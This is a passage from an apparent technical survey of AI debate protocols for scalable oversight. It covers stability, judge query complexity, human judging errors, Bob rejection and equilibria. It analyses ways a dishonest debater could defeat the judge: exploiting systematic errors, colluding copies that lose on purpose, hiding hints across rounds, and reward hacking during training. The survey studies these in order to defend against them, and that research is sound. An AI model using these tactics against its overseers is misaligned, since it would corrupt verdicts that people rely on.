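An honest Alice needs an argument in which she can answer every subquestion, which rules out claims like those about the factors of RSA-2048. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that changing each of Bob's probabilities by less than ε must change the probability of the main claim by less than ρε. The main theorem sets ρ at 1/2.

Without stability, Bob could defeat a correct argument by slightly underestimating the probability of each subclaim. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 subclaims, all of them true. Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%, so the main claim comes out true only 37% of the time. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, his estimate is off by only 0.001, so she gains almost nothing by pointing out the error. Long mathematical proofs often have this structure, since one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof.

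Instability does not help a dishonest Alice, because the limit on her payoff holds for every argument. If no suitable argument exists, honest answers may go unrewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers would notice this because Alice's average payoff would be low.

One way to make an argument stable is to replace each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If the pieces share an error, the majority may be wrong, and both players will then be arguing about the wrong answer. Safety therefore depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check and someone has to justify in another way.

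### A protocol that penalises fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

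For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob can pick one of them at random and have at least about a 26% chance of finding a false subclaim. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and his chance might be only 2%. The rules can forbid such a narrow majority.

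Li and colleagues measure the sensitivity of an argument by its *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which is a different quantity from the ρ in prover-estimator debate. If Bob picks subclaims with the best probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one in each round. To find these probabilities, he gives each subclaim a weight such that the weights of any set of errors that would change the result add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ. For the 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If every one of q subclaims has to be true, ρ equals q.

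Bob catches a false answer over d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, without needing to know which subclaims are false. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does. For proofs with one prover, Chen and colleagues use the condition that a small share of wrong answers must not change the result. Li and colleagues note that this condition implies a low ρ for a single step.

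As in prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion. The number of rounds must also stay small, because with ρ = 4 and ten rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is again only about one in a million. That is still far better than checking everything, since ten rounds of splitting each claim into 99 subclaims would give about 10²⁰ final claims.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If each final claim needs a separate question, Bob and the judge together must ask a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. An argument that splits into two necessary halves 20 times has ρ = 2 and d = 20, so checking it reliably takes on the order of 2²⁰ questions. Guessing is therefore close to the best Bob can do, unless he has another source of information about the answers.

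### Finding the honest strategy

Even if an efficient honest strategy exists, training may not find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study this as a separate problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). They doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and expect AI's advantage over people to come mainly from what it has learned about the world.

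In their model, the debaters know a set of rules that contains the judge's rule, but not which one it is. They debate a series of questions and learn the verdict after each debate, but not the correct answer. For some sets of rules, debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts reveal most about the judge's rule, but a debater who only wants to win has no reason to do so.

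## How much the judge must read and how often it may err

In the proofs for PSPACE, the judge H reads the whole transcript. This takes polynomial time but may still be far too much reading for a person. If a program uses a million bits of memory, the halving game takes up to a million halvings and Alice writes a million bits in each, so the transcript can reach about 10¹² bits. The proofs also assume that H never makes a mistake, but a person would sometimes make mistakes even on the few bits they had time to read.

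### Naming one faulty gate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *debate query complexity* to measure how much the judge must read. For a yes-or-no function f of n input bits, this is the smallest ℓ for which some judge can read at most ℓ bits and always reach the right verdict if the honest player plays well. The judge may read bits from the question or the transcript, and may choose each one based on what it has read so far. The transcript can be any length, and the players have unlimited computing power.

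Suppose that a circuit with m gates computes f, and that each gate combines two bits. The judge then needs to read only log₂ m + 3 bits:

1. Alice, who argues for "yes", writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, which takes log₂ m bits.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it, and the two bits that feed into it.
4. Bob wins if the value does not follow from those two bits, or if he has named the last gate and its value is 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

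If the right answer is "yes", Alice writes the true values and Bob has no gate to name. If it is "no" and she gives the last gate the value 0, Bob names that gate. If she gives it the value 1 instead, at least one gate must have the wrong value for its inputs, because correct values at every gate would have led to 0. Bob names a gate with a wrong value.

For example, suppose the question is whether the string 10110010 contains an odd number of 1s. It contains four, but Alice says "yes". Each gate in the circuit outputs 1 if its two inputs differ.

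| Gate | Inputs | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | bits 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | bits 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | bits 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | gates 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 |

Bob names gate 6. The judge reads the gate's number (three bits), Alice's 0 for that gate, and her 0 and 1 for its inputs, gates 3 and 4. The inputs differ, so the gate should output 1, and Bob wins after the judge has read six bits.

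With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. This count assumes the judge already knows the circuit. A person would also have to look up the type and inputs of the gate Bob names.

Alice has to write a million values in that debate. If the circuit has only AND and OR gates, with negations only at the inputs, the players can instead trace a path back from the last gate. At each OR gate Alice picks an input that she says is 1, and at each AND gate Bob picks one that he says is 0, until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads the path and that bit, so the number of bits read is the circuit's depth plus one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt this method from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson. The method suits shallow circuits, but for a circuit with n² gates and depth n, the judge would read n + 1 bits instead of 2 log₂ n + 3.

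### Checking the judge's own work

The same trick reduces how much the judge must read in any debate with a polynomial-time judge. Some circuit of polynomial size computes the judge's verdict from the question and the transcript. After the original debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit and Bob names one gate. If the circuit has m gates, a new judge needs to read only log₂ m + 3 bits. Since m is polynomial in n, this is at most a constant times log n, written O(log n).

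Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the program also receives an advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. Advice can help answer questions that no program could answer alone. For example, if the answer to every question of length n is "yes" when the nth program halts and "no" otherwise, one bit of advice for each length is enough, although no program can compute that bit for every n. The class includes advice because the definition of query complexity allows a separate judge for each length and does not require a way to find that judge.

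For the converse, suppose the judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a. Each bit has two possible values, so over all possible debates the judge looks at fewer than nᵃ different positions. The players can skip every round that the judge never looks at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits and which verdict it finally reaches. With this table as advice, an ordinary polynomial-time judge can decide the debate.

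Applying the trick again does not reduce how much the judge reads. A judge who reads log₂ m + 3 bits may look at up to about 8m places across different debates, so the new judge's circuit need not be smaller than the old one.

### Are 20 bits enough for a million-bit question?

For functions that depend on every bit of the question, verification takes at least log₂ n queries, where n is the question's length in bits. That is about 20 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough at that length, however complex the problem is, but the upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. The table gives the upper bound for n = 2²⁰.

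| Gates in the original judge's circuit | Bits the new judge reads |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
| n⁵ | 103 |

A counting argument shows that better protocols cannot bring all of these down to 20. There are 2 to the power 2⁶⁰ functions that depend only on the first 60 bits of the question, and each has a circuit with at most about n³ gates. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads at most 50 bits chooses a bit to read at fewer than 2⁵⁰ points and gives at most 2⁵⁰ final verdicts. Such a debate needs at most 2⁵⁰ rounds, so each choice is among fewer than 2⁵² bits. This allows fewer than 2 to the power 2⁵⁶ different judges. Each judge decides at most one function, so almost all of these functions require the judge to read more than 50 bits.

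Therefore, no single multiple of log n works for every problem in PSPACE/poly. Even for a circuit with n⁵ gates, about 10³⁰ here, the judge reads only 103 bits. Alice's task is much less realistic because she has to write down the value of every gate.

The theorem's implications for a human judge are also unclear. Alice can write out the computation of a judge whose circuit is known, but nobody has a circuit for a person's verdict, so the person can at most appear as one step of a larger computation. If Bob disputes that step, the judge must read the question put to the person, which may be much longer than two bits. For a question of l bits, the judge reads about log₂ m + l + 1 bits and the person answers once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how consulting people affects the total, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

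Reading little also limits what a debater can communicate besides the verdict, since a judge who reads 23 bits can learn at most 23 bits about anything. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wants both to win and to hint at the answer to an unrelated question. In their example, the doubly-efficient protocol for random answers, Alice can shift every probability she states slightly up or down without losing. The information in each round grows with the square of the shift, so it may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose testing for discrepancies that persist over a sliding window of rounds. The test gives the judge more work, and they claim only that it limits this one strategy.

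### Lower bounds and circuits

If a function depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to look at each of them in some debate. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. The judge therefore has to read at least log₂ n bits.

Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces how much it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge who errs with probability at most 1/3 must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For each position in the question, they take two questions that differ only at that position and have opposite answers. They build a transcript that fits both questions by letting Alice play as she would on the question where "yes" is right and Bob as he would on the other. A judge who does not look at that position gives the same verdict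 on both questions and is wrong about one. A judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can cover fewer than an eighth of the positions, and so errs on at least 7/16 of the questions.

This does not contradict the 1995 result of Condon and colleagues, in which a judge who tosses O(log n) coins decides every problem in PSPACE after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. Their judge also reads the whole question, but Condon and colleagues count only the bits read from the debate, while debate query complexity includes bits read from the question too.

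Proving a lower bound much above log₂ n for a specific function would be very hard. Suppose someone showed that a problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits. By the upper bound, every circuit for it would satisfy log₂ m + 3 ≥ log₂ n + 6, so it would have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates. Functions with much higher query complexity exist, by a counting argument, but identifying one in NP would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

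### Judges who see only part of the debate at a time

A judge may have time to read a whole debate but be unable to keep it all in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a *windowed judge* can still decide every problem in PSPACE, as long as each statement can have polynomial length. In the TQBF game, for instance, each statement can repeat the formula with all the values chosen so far. The judge then checks that each statement copies the previous statement and adds one value, and that the final values make the formula true. Similarly, an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end.

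The long statements store information that the judge would otherwise have to remember. Without them, a judge who reads the debate once, in order, and can store only about log n bits is much weaker. By the theory of alternation, debates before this judge solve only the problems in P. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) shows that, if both players see everything, these debates never need more than polynomial length, even if the judge also tosses a constant number of coins.

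A human judge who checks every window has many chances to make a mistake. A debate of 100 statements has 98 windows, so if the judge has a 1% chance of misreading each one, the chance of misreading at least one is about 63%. If a player has to name the window that contains the error, the judge reads only that window, and the chance falls back to 1%. This works only if the judge's mistakes are random, because a dishonest player who knew which windows the judge tends to misread would name one of those.

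A few statements from the middle of a debate may also use terms that the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate might narrow to whether an object called the free functor is unique. Both players accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that its uniqueness follows from the statements Alice accepts. Alice cannot reject one of those earlier statements instead, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

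Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example, and do not know whether people are good at checking inferences that contain words they don't understand. A player might slip in a statement that only looks logical. In the physics debates, the verdict depended only on the final round, but Barnes and colleagues let the judge consult earlier rounds to work out what the final claims meant, and a strict window would hide that context.

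### One wrong judgement at the end

Irving and colleagues note that their model treats judges as "limited but free of error". Suppose instead that the judge in the prime-counting game believes 25 is prime but is right about every other number up to 32. Alice claims that there are 12 primes instead of 11, and counts 25 as prime whenever she splits a range. If Bob disputes a range without 25, her count is correct. If he follows 25 all the way down, the judge rules in her favour. If she had truthfully claimed 11, Bob could have steered the debate to 25 and won. One wrong judgement out of 32 is therefore enough to make optimal play produce the answer 12, and one would also be enough with numbers up to 2³⁰⁰.

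In other debates, the honest player can sometimes steer around the judge's mistakes, but the dishonest player can still win if the judge errs at a small fraction of the endings, provided they are the right ones. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns making ten moves each, with two options per move, and Bob should win at all 2²⁰ possible endings. Alice can force a win if the judge errs at every ending that her strategy allows. Her strategy fixes her own ten moves and only Bob's can vary, so it allows 2¹⁰ endings, or about 0.1% of the total. With 50 moves each, errors at about one ending in 10¹⁵ are enough. A judge could therefore pass almost any test on randomly chosen endings and still be useless against a player who knows where the errors are.

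Judges' errors are less serious when they vary from one judge to the next, because a majority vote can correct most of them. If each of five people is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting does not help with an error that all five share, such as believing that 25 is prime.

### Errors in unknown places

UK AISI addresses such shared mistakes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post. As in doubly-efficient debate, the players argue about the result of a long computation M that consults a person, H, so the result may be wrong if H is. The post assumes that H errs on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. Developers would have to deal separately with questions on which they know H errs.

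One remedy is to build M so that it consults H on enough different questions to tolerate the errors. Another is to change the debate. Suppose that Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. The post adds a rule called *Bob rejection*:

- Bob chooses a classifier, which marks some questions as rejected.
- Whenever the debate calls for the person's answer to a rejected question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.
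- The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can force a win exactly when her argument holds under every set of errors of that size. The person's real errors are one such set, and Bob can choose to correct those, so he can always win if the statement is false. But he may also be able to win when it is true, so a loss for Alice shows only that she had no sufficiently robust argument.

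For example, if there are 10,000 possible questions, all equally likely under μ, and ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite 100 answers.

| Alice's claim is true if | "Yes" answers before | "Yes" answers after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| most of 1,000 answers are "yes" | 700 | 600 | Alice |
| all of 1,000 answers are "yes" | 1,000 | 900 | Bob |
| most of 150 answers are "yes" | 150 | 50 | Bob |

In the last case, all the evidence supports Alice. She loses because only 1.5% of the questions are relevant, so Bob can use all his permitted changes on them. A commenter made the same point with a halting oracle in place of the person. If the players debate whether a particular program halts, the oracle's answers about that program are a tiny share of its answers about all programs, and Bob can change all of them. The commenter asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question. He does in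 the version of the protocol described below.

A small share of errors can change the result of a deep argument, even if every step has a comfortable margin. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Changing the result takes 17 errors, or 17% of the papers. If the support for each paper is decided by another such vote, 17² errors out of 99² are enough, or 2.9%. With three levels the share is 0.5%, so Bob can already defeat a true claim when ε is 1%. With ten levels it is about 2 in 100 million. Li and colleagues propose a rule that makes Alice lose if a step is too sensitive, but it does not remove this problem, because their guarantee assumes that the person's answers at the end are correct. Chen and colleagues face a similar limit with one prover, since their condition covers only errors in a small share of all the answers.

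### Which questions count?

The result also depends on the choice of μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. These may be very different. Suppose the judge is wrong about one natural question in 1,000, but the debaters learn to steer half of all debates to those questions. The judge is then wrong half the time, even though the assumption of a low error rate on natural questions was true.

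Developers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but UK AISI points out that developers must still assume people answer most of those questions correctly. The debaters' behavior may also change during training, so an error rate measured early may not hold later.

The classifier is also usually too large to write down in a debate of polynomial length, because it has to give a verdict on every possible question. The post therefore uses frozen copies, an idea from cross-examination. After the players learn the question, the developers take a snapshot of Bob and call it Cliff. Whenever the debate needs the person's answer to a question, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject that question. Each copy starts from the same snapshot, so Cliff cannot adapt his rejections to the course of the debate. To enforce the limit ε, the developers draw questions from μ and count how many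 Cliff rejects, which takes none of the person's time.

Cliff has to work out in advance which of the person's errors might matter anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. It might be easier for Cliff to choose the rejections gradually as the debate goes deeper, but different branches can ask the same question, so one cannot simply divide ε among the branches. It is less clear what happens if the players have limited computing power. They could then consider only sets of errors that they can describe efficiently, and UK AISI expects, without much confidence, that some weaker guarantee would still hold.

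Another commenter asked how to measure ε on questions that have no known answers. One suggestion was to give some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often the answers change. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it a little. The second method would show how much error the developers can guard against while keeping the system useful, which may be less than people actually make.

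### Beliefs that judges already hold

Irving and colleagues worry in particular about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises to refute it that both players accept but the judge does not. A single debate follows only one line of argument, so he cannot defend them all.

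More steps might help. A judge who thinks that 25 is prime may change their mind if Bob can continue the debate and point out that 5 × 5 = 25. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing subjects on which people's unaided answers are biased, and testing whether debates of two or three steps reduce the bias. They also list several ways to get better judges:

- Developers could combine the votes of several judges, or give more weight to those who judge well. Psychologists have partly predicted belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
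- They could change the instructions. In one line of research, people scored higher on science tests when the wording asked about knowledge instead of belief. The evidence on whether time pressure matters is mixed.
- They could train judges, or use debate only for questions on which people judge reliably.

Optimal debaters would try to influence the judge's biases. According to Irving and colleagues, this is good if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and bad otherwise. They also argue from the PSPACE result that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, so it does not by itself establish this for fallible judges.

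Experiments with weak language models as judges suggest some kind of threshold. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate did better on problems in code, logic and mathematics only if the judge was above a certain level of capability.

Judges' errors matter more once developers train a model to win the judge's approval. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model that was trained on mathematics using another language model's scores. When it trained without an opponent, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate lessened this problem.

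Arcadia Alignment found a similar pattern in 2026 without training the models. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and measured how accurate the judge's favourite would be among samples of up to 20. On programming problems, a larger sample raised the judge's confidence in the chosen solution but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the first model reply to the critic raised accuracy further on these problems but lowered it on formal proofs. Using the critic's most damaging criticism instead of a typical one made no significant difference in any of the three kinds of task. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so these differences may not hold more widely.

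### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can take it as true, which gives debaters one way to use a premise the judge would otherwise doubt. The judge then looks for signs of a lie, which may be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two complex cases.

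The assumption that one debater is honest may be false, since both can lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that optimal play is still honest. Suppose the judge favours an honest player more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. A liar facing another liar could then win more than half the time by switching to honesty, however the judge decides debates between two liars.

The instruction is less safe if the honest player can be mistaken. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so they may share a false belief and agree on it sincerely. The judge would then accept it without checking it.

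Training could also be harder if the judge rewards only complete honesty, because a debater who tells fewer lies than before may gain nothing. A commenter thought that lying less might still help when both players lie. If many debates end because one player catches the other in a lie, the more blatant liar will tend to lose, because that player's first catchable lie usually comes sooner. The commenter added that this depends a lot on how much judges reward being right on minor points, since a player caught in a lie will say that the point is irrelevant.

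abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked for a complete rule, and Christiano replied with one that depends on how much of the debate remains. If no rounds remain, the judge gives a best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody has challenged a statement, the judge assumes that each player could have defended every statement in a debate of N rounds. Christiano acknowledged that this is false early in training. Even at the end, it may be true only that neither player expects to gain much from a challenge. What a judge can conclude when two conflicting answers are both defensible for N rounds was, in Christiano's words, "basically the open research question".

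The order of the answers can also bias the judge. If the second player has to give a different answer from the first, a skilled first player will take the best one, and a judge who knows this may excuse weak arguments for the first player's answer. abramdemski suggested hiding who answered first, though the players might find ways to reveal it. Vanessa Kosoy preferred yes-or-no questions with fixed sides, as in the complexity results. Kosoy also proposed that the judge state an honest probability for each answer, and that each player's reward be the probability of their own answer minus that of the opponent's. abramdemski accepted that fixed sides would greatly reduce the problems with this rule. But the rewards still depend on the judge's opinion, so a debater who can exploit a systematic error in it gains as before.

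## What is assumed about optimal play

The complexity class results describe what happens when both players play optimally. A trained system fits that description only if each debater's only objective is to win, the debater with the right answer is strong enough to win, a stable pair of strategies exists, and training gets close to it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### Debaters who want only to win

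In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so no change of outcome can benefit both players and they have nothing to bargain over. Debate is zero-sum because each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues conclude that optimal play stays the same when agents remember past debates. Firms in a cartel can all gain by taking turns winning contracts because the cartel raises the total they share, but two debaters cannot both gain this way because the number of wins in a series of debates is fixed. Any arrangement that gives one agent more wins gives the other fewer, and the other can refuse it by playing to win every time.

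This argument covers only the rewards set by the rules. Suppose Alice gets one point if the verdict is "yes" and Bob gets one if it is "no", but both also value a "yes" at two points because it would let some plan go ahead. Bob then gets one point for winning and two for losing, so he loses on purpose. The judge sees a debate in which Alice's case survives every objection. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share such an interest. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that a player's only payoff is the one the rules assign to the verdict.

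A rule can also accidentally make the game non-zero-sum. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes described a rule for debates in which each player says the other has made a mistake and the judge, unlike the players, cannot tell which mistake is real. Either player may give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate examines next. An honest player can do this a few times, reach an obvious mistake and regain the lost points by winning, while a dishonest player never finds one, however often they choose. Without the deduction, a losing player could steer the debate to a pointless question and force a draw, which worried Barnes as much as a dishonest win.

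If the fee goes to the opponent, the game is still zero-sum. If the fee goes to no one, the players' combined payoff is highest when neither pays it, which gives them a reason not to point out each other's mistakes.

### Players of equal strength

Either player may be the honest one, so developers have to train both to play well, usually as copies of one model. Barnes told Filan that this symmetry was part of the original appeal of debate. Barnes saw little hope for other methods if people do not favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched agents argue.

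Equally able players may face tasks of unequal difficulty. In the prime-counting game, a lying Alice only has to make her numbers add up, while Bob has to work out which half is wrong. Suppose Bob gets this right 90% of the time at each halving. With numbers up to 32, there are five halvings, and he catches the lie in 59% of debates. With 300 halvings, he catches it about once in 50 trillion debates. Swapping the players would not help, because Alice would do no better in Bob's role.

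Barnes and colleagues found less obvious imbalances in their physics debates. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The result seemed worse when the honest debater spent the debate attacking that breakdown than when the honest debater presented a case for the dishonest one to attack. Hubinger warned the team that competitive policy debate has a known imbalance between attack and defence. The team was also concerned that speaking first or last might give an advantage.

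Their rules therefore make the debaters move simultaneously, and each has to present a case as well as attack the other's. When players take turns and see everything, one of them has a strategy that always wins, but there may be no such strategy when they move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Optimal play then means a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues use this term partly because some of their variants have simultaneous turns.

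### How close is close enough?

Optimal play is undefined until the judge's rule is fixed. In the theorems, the judge H is a program chosen before the game starts, but human judges adapt. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater who has a 10% chance of winning and so should raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The weight a judge should give an objection depends on when debaters raise objections, which in turn depends on the weight the judge will give them. The team was fairly sure that its own instructions on this point were wrong.

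With the judge fixed, Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both agents would try to tell the truth, and that self-play, in which a model trains against itself, would find something close to an equilibrium. The PSPACE theorem establishes neither claim. It determines who wins, and a liar who is certain to lose can say anything without changing the result. Training could also become unstable, because a liar that always loses gets no signal about which lies are better. The honest player then stops facing good lies and may lose the ability to answer them. Irving and colleagues warn that dishonest play could then start winning by chance.

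If the judge makes no mistakes, nearly optimal play still limits how often verdicts are wrong. Suppose Alice always argues "yes" and Bob always argues "no", and neither could raise their average chance of winning by more than ε by changing strategy. When "yes" is right, Alice could win every time, so her chance of losing is exactly what she could gain. Wrong verdicts against Alice therefore make up at most ε of all debates. The same is true for Bob, so at most 2ε of all verdicts are wrong, or one in 50 if ε is 1%.

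Developers cannot measure ε. They can see that training has stopped improving the players, but a player with unlimited computing power might still find a better strategy. With an obfuscated argument, both players may have stopped improving even though a perfect Bob would win every debate. Irving and colleagues remark that limited capacity can make a game in which the players see everything behave like one with hidden information. If Bob reads a flaw but cannot recognise it, the flaw is effectively hidden from him.

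Self-play can also cycle between strategies. If a model plays mostly rock, its opponent learns to play paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on. Game theory has a partial remedy for zero-sum games. Suppose that, over a long run, each player does at most ε worse on average than it would have done with the best single strategy in hindsight. Then the players' *average* strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium, even if their current ones never settle. To use this guarantee, developers would have to keep old versions of the model and pick one at random for each question, but they normally deploy only the latest.

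### Cross-examination may have no equilibrium

All this assumes there is an equilibrium to approach. Every finite game has one if each player can pick a complete plan at random and keep the choice secret. Cross-examination deliberately removes this secrecy, and Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two illustrates the problem. Partners must play the same move or their team loses. All four players are copies of each other, and partners cannot coordinate without the other team knowing. Suppose the game is a draw if both teams fail to match.

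If one team always plays rock, the other plays paper, the first switches to scissors, and the cycle never ends. Choosing at random does not help, because partners who each pick one of the three moves independently match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock then wins two thirds of the games outright and is as likely to win as to lose the rest. Partial randomness also fails, because a team that does not match can at best draw, and some fixed move played by both partners always does better on average. So the best reply to any strategy is a fixed move, and no two fixed moves are best replies to each other.

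Like the partners, the copies of a debater in cross-examination have to agree with each other but cannot share a secret. A smaller version of the earlier ring shows how this affects a debate. It has three variables, each of which must differ from the other two. This is impossible with only two values, so the right answer is "no". Alice claims that it is possible, Bob names a pair of variables, and a different copy of Alice gives the value of each. Bob wins if the two values are equal.

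| Situation | Bob's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer | at least 1/2 |
| Alice knows how often Bob names each pair | at most 1/3 |
| Alice's copies share a table picked at random in secret | 1/3 |

If each copy's answer is fixed, at least one pair of answers is equal, and Bob wins every time if he knows which pair to name. If the copies answer at random, at least two of the three do not favor opposite answers, and those two agree at least half the time. But if Alice can adapt to Bob, she makes only one pair equal and chooses the pair he names least often, which he names at most a third of the time. There is therefore no equilibrium, because Bob can always raise his chance of winning to at least a half and Alice can always lower it to at most a third. Letting Alice keep a secret restores the equilibrium, but then Alice, the liar, wins two thirds of the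 debates.

The NEXP proof avoids the problem by freezing Alice's state before Bob moves, so that he knows how her copies will answer. Training does not follow that order, because each update can also adapt Alice to Bob's habits. Bob can keep up only if he can predict the current Alice, not just the versions he has met before. Barnes and colleagues expected that training might produce strange or unstable behaviour even when the debaters are copies of one model.

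### Can a physical machine reach equilibrium?

A commenter on Hubinger's July 2020 post about alignment proposals and complexity classes raised a more general objection concerning every protocol on the post's list that goes beyond P.

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, HCH, debate, market making and recursive reward modelling would solve problems outside P.
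3. So nobody can build a machine that follows the equilibrium policies of these proposals.
4. The existing arguments that these proposals are safe concern their equilibrium policies.
5. So these arguments do not establish that any machine trained in these ways would be safe.

Another commenter pointed out that ordinary computers can solve problems outside P, though the time required soon becomes impractical. The first commenter replied that "can" meant "can in practice". For debate, the second premise also assumes that P differs from PSPACE.

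Even with these repairs, the argument only rules out a machine that plays optimally on large instances of *every* problem in PSPACE or EXP. Doubly-efficient debate excludes most of those problems for this reason. Equilibrium policies depend on the problem, and some are easy to carry out. For example, if the judge uses the halving game to check a computation that both players can run, an ordinary machine can play the honest side perfectly.

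A commenter summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* thought that the argument took the classes too literally. P stands for what a person can do, so the first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems a person cannot, which is much less plausible. People do not really match P either. The commenter could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The argument's proponent had read the post literally, and also found it plausible that AI can give at most a polynomial speedup over humans.

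Hubinger agreed that conclusions about equilibrium need not carry over to real models, but he did not think this was necessarily bad for the proposals. It means the proposals need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium. He described the proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory.

The newsletter's commenter defended studying optimal play by comparing it with reinforcement learning, where people trust an algorithm more if it started from a proof of convergence, even if the proof's assumptions fail in practice. The comparison somewhat overstates the class results. A convergence proof shows that training reaches the optimum under ideal conditions, while the debate theorem shows only that the optimum is desirable. The theorem is still useful for rejecting protocols, because if lying wins at optimal play, better training will only make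 matters worse.

In 2021, Filan similarly asked Barnes whether anyone can train agents to do well in these debates, given that PSPACE and NEXP contain so many intractable problems. Barnes answered that the claim is about problems whose answers both debaters know, and that if such a problem is also in the right class, optimal play is to give the correct answer. Barnes called unlimited computing power "a totally unreasonable assumption" and expected real models to have tricks or intuitions that solve some seemingly intractable problems, but not arbitrary ones.

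On this reading, a complexity class contains the problems that could be solved under the judge's supervision, but whether a given problem in the class is solved depends on the system.

### Do the classes matter for questions of a fixed size?

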